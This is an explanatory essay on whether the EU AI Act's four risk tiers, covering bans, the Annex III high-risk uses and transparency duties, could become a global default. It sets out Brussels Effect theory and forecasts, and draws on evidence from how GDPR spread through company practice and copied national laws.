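# Will the EU's Risk Categories Become the World's Default Definition of Dangerous AI?

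## The EU's risk categories and what a global default would mean

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems into four risk tiers: prohibited, high-risk, subject to transparency duties (often called limited risk) and minimal risk. The Commission shows these tiers as a pyramid on its *AI Act* page, where it also calls the law the first comprehensive one on AI worldwide. Governments and companies elsewhere that want to say which AI is dangerous can therefore borrow these ready-made categories.

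The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Legislators weighed these in advance and wrote down the results as lists of practices and uses, so a company mostly looks its product up in the lists instead of measuring either one. The pyramid is a little misleading about what other countries could borrow, because it suggests a scale on which each system has been measured.

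### From the bans to the untouched remainder

The first step in classifying a product is to check whether it is an AI system. The legal definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes most machine learning, old and new.

The next stop is Article 5, the bans. Eight of them have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover, among other things, social scoring, harmful manipulation, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Two more came with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that appears in the Official Journal as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). One bans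 AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other bans systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. (The Commission merges them when it counts, and so arrives at nine bans where the text has ten.)

The new bans cover "nudification" apps whose whole purpose is to undress people in photographs. They also cover general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them without serious technical work and their makers lack reasonable safeguards against this. For these generators, the ban depends on what the system can do and how well its maker has guarded it, whereas classification in the high-risk tier depends almost entirely on intended purpose.

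An AI system that is not banned can be high-risk in either of two ways. The first is through product law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on particular kinds of product. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives medical devices, toys and radio equipment as examples in *Risk levels*. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if the product law also requires an assessment by an outside body before sale. The Omnibus narrowed both conditions. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency, user assistance or quality control does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A product that needs the outside assessment only for reasons such as radio interference no longer meets the second condition.

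An AI system can also be classified as high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas. In the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, these areas are biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential services such as credit, insurance and public benefits; law enforcement; migration and border control; and courts and elections. The list includes credit scoring but not financial fraud detection, and software that tries to sway voters but not software that handles a campaign's logistics. The Commission can add uses without a new law, but only within the eight areas and only if the risk at least equals that of the uses already listed. Legislators would have to change the Act itself to add a danger outside those areas, such as a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen.

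Being on the list is not quite final. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. To qualify, the system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human review;
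- prepare the ground for an assessment that comes later.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption from the high-risk category. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, decides whether a system qualifies, documents that decision before sale and registers the system in an EU database. No authority approves the decision beforehand, though one may ask for the reasoning afterwards.

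Article 50 adds transparency duties for certain functions. According to the summary in EUbusiness' *European Artificial Intelligence Act*, people must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot and when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits. Deepfakes must be labelled, and generative systems must mark their output so that software can detect it. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, as Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*. A high-risk system that includes a chatbot carries both the high-risk and the transparency duties, so the tiers overlap, although the pyramid shows them as separate.

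The great majority of AI systems are on none of these lists and count as minimal risk. Their makers may sign up to voluntary codes but have almost no obligations apart from Article 4, which requires every provider and every deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system in its work) to support AI literacy among staff. The Omnibus softened that duty, and nobody now has to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

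The popular names of the tiers are less precise than the legal tests behind them. The Bundesnetzagentur classifies recommendation algorithms as limited risk, whereas EUbusiness classifies them as minimal risk. EUbusiness's classification looks closer to the law, since none of the duties just listed applies specifically to recommendations. If a national regulator and a specialist publisher can differ over such a common product, "limited risk" may well mean something else again in a foreign statute or company policy.

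The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many systems. It regulates systems by the risks they pose and these models by their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). The heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

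### A hiring tool and a spam filter

A tool that reads CVs, compares them with a job description and gives recruiters a ranked shortlist is plainly an AI system. Article 5 does not forbid ranking applicants, though it would forbid a version that also read employees' emotions at work. The tool is not a safety component of a toy or a medical device, so Annex I is irrelevant. It does fall under Annex III, because point 4(a) covers systems for recruitment or selection and explicitly mentions filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

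The vendor could reply that recruiters make the decision and can overrule the software. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance rejects this argument in an almost identical case. The tool is high-risk because its scores and rankings are a primary input to the decision, whoever signs it off. The exception probably wouldn't apply anyway under the profiling rule, because the tool scores individuals on their skills and history.

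Once the duties apply, the vendor must run a risk-management process, meet quality criteria for its training data, keep technical documentation, secure the system against attack and complete a conformity assessment, which checks before sale that the system meets the legal requirements. The vendor of a hiring tool carries out this assessment itself. Among the Annex III uses, only the biometric ones currently involve outside assessors.

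A small change in purpose can change whether software counts as high-risk, even when the underlying language model is the same. The Commission exempts software that schedules interviews, confirms a lawyer's bar membership against the official register, or sorts the contents of CVs into a searchable database. Software that helps an applicant polish a CV falls outside Annex III because the applicant, not the employer, controls it.

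A spam filter is easier to classify. It is an AI system because it infers from a message whether to call it junk. It matches no ban and is not a safety component of a product. Sorting email falls under none of the eight areas in Annex III, so the Article 6(3) exception is irrelevant, and a filter that neither converses nor generates content has no obligations under Article 50. It is therefore minimal-risk, and the Bundesnetzagentur and EUbusiness both use it as their stock example of that tier. But if a vendor sold much the same classifier to employers to discard weak job applications, the product would fall under Annex III, like the CV ranker.

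The Commission's worked examples are guidance and do not bind courts. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification, but on 19 May it released only a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gave the end of the year as the target for the final version.

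### The law as it stands in December 2026

The presidents of the European Parliament and the Council signed the Omnibus on 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun. It left the four tiers standing and moved the calendar:

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
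| Two new bans | none | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged, but generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up national authorities. In practice the postponement may last longer than the table suggests, because a high-risk system already on the EU market when the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. If even one unit is lawfully on sale by then, all later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A vendor that launches its CV ranker in early 2027 and leaves the design alone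 might never owe the high-risk duties for that version. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

The Omnibus also moved machinery into a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply. Instead, it requires the Commission to write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission can lift particular AI Act duties where the law covering that product already gives equivalent protection.

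The high-risk tier, which has the most detailed duties, has never been in operation, so a government outside Europe that copies its rules today is copying a plan. The EU has also changed those rules since 2024, and any government that copied them that year has the earlier version.

### Reach beyond the EU's borders

Some organisations outside the EU have to use the categories. Article 2, reproduced in *Article 2 Scope* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies the Act to any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever that provider is, and to providers and deployers in other countries if the system's output is used in the EU. *Draft Commission guidelines on high-risk AI implications for the workplace*, by another law firm, Faegre Drinker, gives the example of a US or UK company that may fall directly under the Act because its recruitment tool assesses candidates based in the EU.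 A company in Ohio that uses the same tool to fill a job in Ohio from local applicants has no obligations under the Act.

This reach is called extraterritorial scope, and people often have it in mind when they say that Brussels regulates the world. It is weaker than setting a global default. According to Brookings, in *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, the Act will affect AI systems in many countries and inspire similar laws, but a "Brussels effect" means that EU rules become worldwide standards without coercion, through the pull of a market of 450 million consumers. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term in a similar sense, for the EU's power to set rules that the rest of the world comes to follow without being forced to.

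Usage has since spread well beyond Bradford's. The privacy scholar Graham Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, finds four different things going under the one name:

1. Extraterritorial application, where EU law itself binds people and companies abroad.
2. Legislative emulation, where another country writes much of the EU law into its own. Greenleaf's example is Chile.
3. Corporate adoption, where companies extend the EU's rule to their worldwide operations because that suits them. This is Bradford's main sense, and Greenleaf's example is the AI developer Anthropic.
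4. Adoption in international agreements and technical standards, which then shape national laws at one remove from Brussels. Greenleaf points to the Council of Europe's AI convention and the AI principles of the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies.

Greenleaf classes corporate adoption as de facto and the rest as mainly de jure (working through law). Evidence for one of the four is easy to mistake for evidence of another. If an American vendor labels its CV-ranking software "high-risk" for its French customers, that shows only extraterritorial scope. If it also applies the same label and checks to the version it sells only in the US, the EU category has started to spread where EU law doesn't require it.

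### Four tests of a default

A default is what people use when nothing compels them to. The extraterritorial scope of the EU's rules is therefore not evidence of a default, however many companies it affects. Each of Greenleaf's other three senses provides a test, and the question of dangerous AI requires one more.

1. Firms elsewhere classify by the EU tiers. The telling cases are products that never reach the EU. A company policy that asks of every new system, in every market, whether Annex III would cover it would count in full; a separate compliance file for European customers would not.
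2. Other countries' laws use the same tiers and lists. It is not enough for a law to call itself "risk-based", since almost any safety law treats larger risks more strictly. Better evidence would be a tier of outright bans, a high-risk list that overlaps with Annex III, or an exception built like Article 6(3). A law that borrows the phrase "high-risk" and fills it with other contents passes only in part.
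3. Treaties or standards carry the categories. A treaty that commits states to assess the risks of AI leaves each of them free to draw its own lines. The categories travel only if the text, or a standard that companies certify against, brings the EU's lines with it.
4. People use the tiers to judge frontier systems, the AI models and systems at or near the highest general capability of their time. The people who matter here are developers deciding whether to release a model, officials deciding whether to intervene, and the outside testers who advise both.

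The EU's categories could pass the first three tests and still fail the fourth. Employers on every continent might come to treat a CV ranker as high-risk, under local laws modelled on Annex III, while everyone who assesses the most capable models relies on something else, such as capability evaluations or a legal threshold based on training compute. The way the tiers work gives some reason to expect this split. Annex III classifies systems by their intended use, and a frontier model has no single use until someone builds it into a product. Most of the harms on the list, such as a refused loan, a misjudged asylum claim or a wrongly marked exam, also affect people one at a time. These harms are serious, but people who worry about frontier systems usually mean something else by "dangerous".

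## Why firms apply one jurisdiction's rules everywhere

The first of the four tests of a default depends on the market route, in which companies follow EU rules even where no law requires them to. Bradford (2014) argued in *Exporting Standards* that companies would often prefer laxer rules but adjust because the alternatives cost more, and set out five conditions under which this happens.

### Bradford's five conditions

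The jurisdiction needs a large market, and its influence on a firm depends on how much the firm sells there compared with what it sells, or could sell, elsewhere. American carmakers sold almost no cars in the EU, so an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in vehicles had little effect on them. Japanese and Korean carmakers, which had many European customers, did adjust.

It also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish firms that ignore them, if necessary by shutting them out of the market. Many Asian economies lacked this when Bradford wrote, because their markets had grown faster than their regulators. The EU lacks it in areas such as corporate taxation, where member states have kept the powers.

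A capable regulator must also want strict rules if firms are to apply them abroad. A firm that sells one product in two countries has to build it to the stricter standard, so the laxer one has no effect on the product. Where the EU prefers light rules, or its members cannot agree on strict ones, firms have no stricter EU standard to apply elsewhere. Sometimes two countries are each stricter on different points, and a firm with a single product follows a combination that neither country required.

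The AI Act may not always satisfy this third condition. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, points out that the EU has limited powers over fundamental rights, so another country's AI law could well protect them more strictly. A company would then have to change a product that met the EU's rules before selling it there.

Strict rules also need targets that cannot move away, which economists call inelastic. Consumers stay in Europe whatever the EU requires of their toys, so a seller must meet the requirements or lose those customers. Capital is more mobile, and a tax on financial transactions could push trading to another financial centre. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected consumers who buy AI to stay in the EU, but thought a manufacturer that buys it might build its next factory elsewhere if EU rules on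 AI in machinery became expensive enough.

A jurisdiction that meets these four conditions can make foreign firms obey its rules when they sell on its territory. For the rules to spread further, the product or conduct must also be hard to divide by market. Bradford calls this non-divisibility and distinguishes three kinds:

- Legal. The EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell after the American authorities had cleared it. Two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the deal was dead everywhere.
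- Technical. Google changed its data practices worldwide because it had difficulty isolating the data it collected in Europe.
- Economic. A firm could make two versions but would lose the savings of large-scale production, as many chemical manufacturers found under the EU's REACH regulation.

DVDs, by contrast, are easy to divide because region codes let distributors vary content and prices by territory. Working conditions are also easy to divide, since a company can give its staff in France longer holidays than its staff in Texas. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said that non-divisibility is the most analytically important part of the theory, because it explains why the same company follows one rule globally but takes advantage of local differences on another. Non-divisibility can also disappear, since a company that finds a uniform rule expensive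 has a reason to find a way to separate its markets.

### Leave, keep two versions, or run one

Siegmann and Anderljung restated these conditions as a choice a company makes. When the EU adopts a strict rule, a multinational can leave the EU market, sell a compliant product there and a different one elsewhere, or sell the compliant product everywhere. Only the last option is a Brussels Effect in the market sense.

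Three quantities decide between one version and two:

- *A* is the added cost of applying the EU rules to sales outside the EU.
- *B* is the benefit of doing so, for instance because customers there pay more for a product they trust. It is negative if the rules make the product less attractive.
- *D* is the cost of keeping two versions, including duplicated engineering, separate paperwork and some means of telling which customer should get which.

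A single version is the better choice when *A* − *B* < *D*. The cost of developing a compliant version doesn't affect this comparison, because any firm that stays in the EU has to pay it.

At the same time, the firm decides whether to leave the EU market. It will stay if its EU profit, after the cost of complying there, exceeds the smaller of *D* and *A* − *B*, because it can choose the cheaper way of staying. All this assumes that a product that complies with EU rules also complies with every other regulator's rules. Siegmann and Anderljung made this assumption for simplicity, but Almada's point about stricter laws elsewhere is a reason to doubt it.

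A hypothetical vendor sells software that ranks CVs. If an EU rule requires more representative training data, the vendor has to collect new data and retrain its model. It could keep the old model for customers elsewhere, but would then have to test, update and support two models. If the rule instead requires a person to check every low score, and the vendor employs the checkers, it can switch this service on or off by country in each customer's account.

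| Made-up figures, € million a year | Trained model | Setting switched by country |
|---|---|---|
| Profit outside the EU | 30 | 30 |
| EU profit before compliance | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of complying in the EU | 3 | 3 |
| *A*: added cost of EU rules elsewhere | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| *B*: benefit elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *D*: cost of two versions | 4 | 0.1 |
| **Total profit if it leaves the EU** | 30 | 30 |
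| **Total profit with two versions** | 33 | 36.9 |
| **Total profit with one version** | 35 | 35 |

Applying the EU rule elsewhere costs a net €2 million in both cases. In the first case, a second model would cost €4 million, so the vendor retrains once and sells the result everywhere. In the second, a switch to turn off the human check outside Europe costs only €0.1 million, so customers there don't get the check. The vendor would leave the EU only if its profit there before compliance fell below €5 million in the first case or €3.1 million in the second.

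*D* depends mostly on how early in development the two versions have to split, which Siegmann and Anderljung call early or late forking. A rule about training data forces an early fork, and the developer then needs two versions of everything built on that data. Tesla had a late fork when European driver-assistance rules changed in 2018, so it cut back its Autopilot functions in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Large AI models can fork early or late. A second version is fairly cheap if the developer can meet a requirement by fine-tuning a finished model (training it a little further on selected data) or by filtering its output, but not if the requirement affects the original training.

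*A* is small when a firm pays for compliance once and large when the cost grows with the number of customers. A study for the Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues, cited by Siegmann and Anderljung, estimated that a new quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. A company that has bought such a system for Europe can extend it to other markets fairly cheaply. Human oversight is more like content moderation on social media, which requires more moderators as the number of users grows.

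A firm that already makes separate products for Europe has paid much of *D* before the new rule arrives, so it is more likely to keep them separate.

### What two forecasts of 2022 expected from the AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, when the Act was still a Commission proposal and ChatGPT did not exist. They thought the general conditions favourable. Europe accounted for at least 15% of the world's AI market, and large multinationals dominated the industry. But the Commission expected only 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk, and many of those were in public services or other fields with few global suppliers. So they rated the proposal part by part:

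| Part of the proposal | Will firms apply it outside the EU? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI in products already under safety law, such as medical devices | Likely, where the requirements are new | Makers tend to sell one product worldwide, and changing it can mean repeating costly safety studies |
| Hiring, firing and allocating work | Plausible | Depends on whether buyers see compliance as a mark of quality, and on how regional the industry is |
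| General AI systems and foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses) | Likely for some | Depends on whether compliance requires changes to the original training |
| Remote biometric identification and legal software | Perhaps | Buyers of contentious technology may want the strictest standard |
| Government uses, education, credit and critical infrastructure | Unlikely | Markets are mostly national or regional |
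| Transparency notices | Likely for some | Cheap to extend, but also cheap to confine to Europe |
| Ban on manipulation | Perhaps | Social media companies might have to redesign their recommendation algorithms |
| Bans on social scoring and live facial recognition | Unlikely | They apply mainly to governments |

"Likely for some" overstates how likely the effect is for the notices. Elsewhere in the same report, Siegmann and Anderljung expected the notices to have only a very weak effect unless customers came to see disclosure as a sign of a trustworthy product.

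They also compared the duties within the high-risk tier. Documentation seemed likely to spread, because a company that has written it for European customers loses little by giving it to others. So did work on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, when it improves a model that the company sells everywhere. Risk management could spread indirectly, because a company that finds a fault in its European product may feel obliged to fix it in America too, especially if an American court could find that it knew about the fault. The same worry might instead lead a cautious company to separate its products and risk teams, so that a fault found in Europe would not be evidence of one in the products it sells elsewhere. The effect of the data rules was the hardest to predict. Under these rules, separate versions would have to diverge early in development, which favours building only one. But the rules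 also require data that suit the place where the system is used, and if that meant training on European data, companies would need a separate European model anyway.

A company can adopt these duties without adopting the EU's categories. It might document every model to the EU standard without checking whether Annex III covers it. Siegmann and Anderljung expected something similar of governments. They thought the requirements for high-risk systems might be the Act's most important export, even to countries that defined risk differently, but were unsure how much influence the Annex III list would have.

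In a more sceptical forecast published at Brookings two months earlier, Alex Engler also expected the clearest effect in regulated products, because a manufacturer saves money by running one conveyor belt instead of two. Even there, foreign manufacturers, their governments and international standards bodies would also influence the technical standards that give the Act its detail.

For software outside regulated products, Engler distinguished platforms from local tools. LinkedIn's algorithms for recommending job candidates learn from a single worldwide network of users, so Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, could hardly change them for Europe alone. A developer of CV-screening software often builds separate models for different jobs and languages, and could apply the Act's rules only to the European ones. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*, a shorter version of the argument,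 says that separate processes are inefficient but much easier to run in software than in a factory. Some products fall in between. A vendor of staff-management software might comply everywhere so that multinational clients can use it in their European offices, or it might charge more for European use.

The two forecasts agree more than their tone suggests. Both expected a strong effect for physical products, and neither expected companies to apply the rules for government AI abroad. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from different definitions of the Brussels Effect. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term for any spread of EU rules, even a partial one and whatever the cause, while Engler reserves it for standards the EU sets unilaterally. If Japanese robot makers help write a European standard and then follow it worldwide, Siegmann and Anderljung can count that fully as a Brussels Effect,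 but Engler would see it as evidence of the limits of EU power.

They do disagree about *D* for software. Engler treats code as flexible in general, whereas Siegmann and Anderljung think *D* depends on where in development the versions split. Engler's view is more convincing for hiring tools. The invented vendor above had a single trained model, but a real vendor with separate models for German and English CVs has already paid for much of the separation. Siegmann and Anderljung were unsure about such tools, partly because the traits that predict a good employee may differ between regions. Their case is stronger for large general models that many products share, which Engler did not analyse.

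Their positions reverse on chatbot notices. Engler expected most websites to tell all visitors that they are talking to a machine, because firms would not build a second chatbot just to avoid one line of text. Phone apps might differ, since companies often tailor them to each country already. Siegmann and Anderljung replied, in effect, that a website can limit the notice to visitors with European IP addresses. With *A* and *D* both close to zero, the outcome depends on *B*, whether customers elsewhere like being told.

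Parts of both forecasts are now out of date. General-purpose models have their own rules, and most of the Act no longer applies to machinery, which was an example in both forecasts. The high-risk duties have not yet begun, so nobody can yet check either forecast against how companies behave under them in Europe.

### Crum's alternative: mutual learning

Both forecasts concern how far the EU's rules will spread. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, questions whether the EU is best described as a "rule-setter". The alternative is experimentalist governance, a concept from the political theorists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. In this model, several jurisdictions face the same problem, none of them knows which tools will work, and no central authority decides for them. Each jurisdiction, including the EU, tries something, watches how the others do and copies what seems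 to suit its circumstances. Their rules may converge over time, or stay different where conditions differ.

Crum gives two main reasons why AI firms may not apply one jurisdiction's rules everywhere, the first of which is the market. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, spread partly because a few giant platforms run worldwide networks that are hard to split. Crum argues that AI applications are "far from non-divisible", meaning that firms can offer different versions in different places. Customers can switch models fairly easily, and software developers and carmakers tailor models to particular uses. Governments, which buy many of the larger systems, can also set their own terms.

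The second reason is that the Act, in Crum's view, is too procedural and unfinished to serve as a template. It leaves much of its substance to technical standards and codes of practice, which European standards bodies coordinate with their counterparts abroad. It also combines two strategies. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and either strategy could come to dominate.

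The argument that firms can offer different versions in different jurisdictions is stronger for applications than for the models underneath them. Developers decide whether to make one version or two based on their own costs, and training two models can be expensive even when customers can easily switch between models. Crum's reading of the Act as unfinished has held up well since the Omnibus. But legislators justified the delay with reasons internal to the EU, so the delay is only weak evidence that they were learning from other jurisdictions.

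Crum describes the Brussels Effect and experimentalism as points on a spectrum, so evidence will rarely rule out either. But Crum disagrees with Siegmann and Anderljung's 2022 forecast about which parts of the Act other governments would be most likely to copy. They expected it to be the high-risk requirements. Crum thinks the bans are more likely, because they are among the few parts of the Act that state concretely what is forbidden.

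## How GDPR spread: company practice and copied laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's law on personal data. Legislators adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. Under GDPR, an organisation needs a legal basis for handling personal data, such as consent or a contract, and may collect only what it needs. People have the right to see the data an organisation holds about them, to have it corrected or deleted, and to take it to another service.

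Treasury & Risk's *The Europeans Are Winning the Global Privacy Debate* (October 2018) already described GDPR as "the de facto global standard" for judging other countries' privacy rules. This could refer to company practice or to legislation. Most companies did not give everyone GDPR's protections. Many governments did copy the law, but governments had been copying European privacy law for decades before GDPR existed.

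### What companies promised their users

In May 2018 Microsoft announced that it would extend the main GDPR rights to its consumer customers worldwide. Google and Facebook rewrote their privacy policies that spring and showed essentially the same text to Europeans and Americans. These changes looked like what believers in the Brussels Effect expected, which Rustad and Koenig's *Towards a Global Data Privacy Standard* calls a "race to the top."

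Facebook's conduct was less uniform than its policy, as Frankenreiter recounts in *Cost-Based California Effects*. Until 2018, its Irish subsidiary provided the service to users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East. GDPR covers companies established in the EU even when their users live elsewhere, so these users would have had its protection. Shortly before the law took effect, Facebook made an American company their provider instead. It made them much the same promises as it made Europeans, but they could not ask a European regulator to enforce them. Facebook also said it would use facial recognition only on people who turned it on. This was true for Europeans, but for many Americans it was on by default. The US Federal Trade Commission included this in the complaint that Facebook settled for $5 billion in 2019.

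Frankenreiter tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites weekly from November 2017 to October 2019 to find out whether other companies had gone as far as Google and Facebook. The sample included 357 popular American versions of sites run from outside the EU. The rest served users in Germany or in Britain, then still in the EU. In the two weeks around GDPR's start, new text made up almost 20% of the average American policy, far more than at any other time. But 37% of the American sites added nothing between April and July 2018, and only 18% changed their policies as much as Google and Facebook did.

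A company can change its privacy policy without giving all its users new rights. Pinterest, for example, showed everyone the same policy but reserved several of the rights in it for Europeans. Frankenreiter therefore used a sample of 246 sites whose policies were scored by hand on nine GDPR requirements, seven of which are rights that users have against the company.

| Policies in October 2018 | Average score out of 9 | Sites meeting more than half |
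|---|---|---|
| European sites | 6.13 | 76% |
| American sites, promises to Europeans | 2.98 | 35% |
| American sites, promises to Americans | 1.23 | 7% |

Of the 150 American sites in this sample, 58 promised Europeans more than they promised Americans. The other 92 treated the two groups equally, but most promised little to either. Some of the benefit spilled over to Americans, whose terms improved at 44 sites but got worse at ten.

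Frankenreiter also tested whether the cost of keeping two versions explained why some companies treated everyone alike. If it did, small sites should have been more likely than large ones to offer everyone the same rights, because telling users apart has fixed costs that a large site can absorb more easily. Sites with many European visitors should also have been more likely to do so than sites with few. But among the 70 American sites that strengthened their policies, larger sites were more likely to treat everyone alike, and the share of European visitors made no significant difference. Dating and adult sites, whose customers have obvious reasons to care about privacy, were also more likely to treat everyone alike.

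This suggests that, in Siegmann and Anderljung's model, *B*, the benefit of offering the protections outside Europe, mattered more than *D*, the cost of two versions. The benefit may have been political as well as commercial. Frankenreiter suggests that the largest companies may have hoped to persuade American regulators that no new privacy law was necessary. The sample of seventy sites is small, but the result fits what Airbnb did. In April 2018 it told its American users that they could ask it to erase their personal information, then in January 2019 it restricted complete deletion to "certain jurisdictions". That change would have been harder if Airbnb had been unable to separate its users.

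Counting websites understates how many people got GDPR-style promises, because four of the five biggest online services chose to comply globally, and they have far more users than the average site in the sample.

### What happened to tracking

A company can easily limit a right to deletion by country because it can refuse requests from everywhere else. Changes to how a website works may be harder to confine. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) examines one such change. Web pages often fetch adverts, analytics tools or videos from other companies' servers, and those companies can use the connection to collect data about the visitor. Peukert and colleagues recorded these connections for 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and sorted the sites by where the owner and the audience were.

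| Owner | Audience | Does GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in those that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside | Outside | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The figures are estimates of the immediate change when GDPR took effect, after allowing for existing trends. Only the last row bears on the market route, because the law did not apply to those sites. They contacted about 15 outside domains on average, so a fall of 2.2% means roughly one domain fewer for every three websites. By November 2018 they were contacting more outside domains than before GDPR. Their use of domains that set cookies (small files that let a company recognise a returning visitor) had also recovered by October, but it fell again at about the time that Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox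 began blocking such cookies.

Peukert and colleagues see a hint of a Brussels Effect in the initial drop, but fear of GDPR's extraterritorial scope may explain some of it instead. In 2018 it was hard to tell when a foreign website counted as targeting Europeans, and the maximum fine had just risen from at most €600,000 to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A small site owner in Toronto might well have removed a few trackers in case the law applied, and the websites that cut back were in fact mostly the less popular ones. The study has no comparison group that GDPR could not have affected, so Peukert and colleagues are cautious about saying that GDPR caused the drop. They show, however, that the Facebook–Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal of March 2018 cannot explain all of it.

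The two studies measured different things. One found that the largest sites were more likely to extend rights, and the other found that smaller sites removed trackers. Both found that companies did much less for people outside Europe than for Europeans.

### Counting the copies

Greenleaf counted 172 countries with data privacy laws by March 2025, 52 years after Sweden passed the first national one (*172 countries with data privacy laws*, 2025). The count includes only laws that comprehensively cover the private sector, the public sector or both, and that meet minimum standards based on international agreements. A newer tally by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, finds data protection frameworks in 179 of 240 jurisdictions (*Notes on the updated global privacy law and DPA directory*). That tally must include many territories that are not states, so the two totals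 are not directly comparable.

GDPR does not account for all these laws. Greenleaf found 89 countries with such laws in 2012, according to an abstract reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2012). In *Global Data Privacy Laws 2017*, Greenleaf (2017) reported 120 by January 2017. The total rose by about six countries a year between those dates and at about the same rate from then until 2025. GDPR therefore did not obviously make countries legislate faster, though the comparison is rough, partly because the Commission proposed GDPR in 2012 and some governments anticipated it.

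GDPR may have had more influence on what the laws contain. Greenleaf measures how European a country's law is by counting how many of ten principles it includes. These principles, such as limits on sending data to countries with weak protection, were in the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, which GDPR later replaced. They were not in either of two documents from the early 1980s, the OECD's privacy guidelines and Convention 108, a data protection treaty of the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU). Greenleaf uses the nine elements those two documents share to define a data privacy law.

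When 128 countries had data privacy laws, the 75 laws from outside Europe contained an average of at least seven of the ten European principles, according to slides on the Council of Europe's website. The average was six among the 20 largest economies outside Europe with such a law. Many countries therefore had laws close to the European model of 1995 by about the time GDPR took effect. The scores do not prove that these countries copied the principles from Europe, and they do not measure enforcement.

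The best figures for GDPR itself are Greenleaf's estimates, given in Swift (2023), *The GDPR resonates globally, perhaps even more outside Europe than in it*. Of the 42 countries that had passed data protection laws since 2017, almost all were outside Europe and, in Greenleaf's view, strongly influenced by GDPR. Including laws that anticipated GDPR before it took effect raises the number of countries outside Europe to as many as 67. Greenleaf said that "which bits of the GDPR are emulated varies a great deal".

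The number of countries with a data privacy law will also become less informative as fewer are left without one. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf concluded for the first time that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new laws. The Commission has proposed significant changes to GDPR, so countries that copied the 2016 text may soon have an older version of the law, as early copiers of the AI Act already do.

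### Adequacy, the reward for a similar law

GDPR gives governments a commercial reason to copy it. It restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU, but the Commission can issue an adequacy decision for a country whose protection it finds "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Companies can then send personal data there without extra safeguards. Without a decision, they usually have to rely on standard contract clauses or another legal ground. Some countries have copied these transfer rules too. Saudi Arabia, for example, published four sets of its own standard clauses in 2024, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*.

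Adequacy decisions were already available before GDPR, under the 1995 directive. Argentina passed a law in 2000 that followed the directive, which made it an almost certain candidate for approval, according to Malwarebytes' *GDPR*. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (Bhatti, 2026) cites a study in which digital trade rose by up to 14% in countries that obtained approval, with gains in their trade with one another as well as with the EU.

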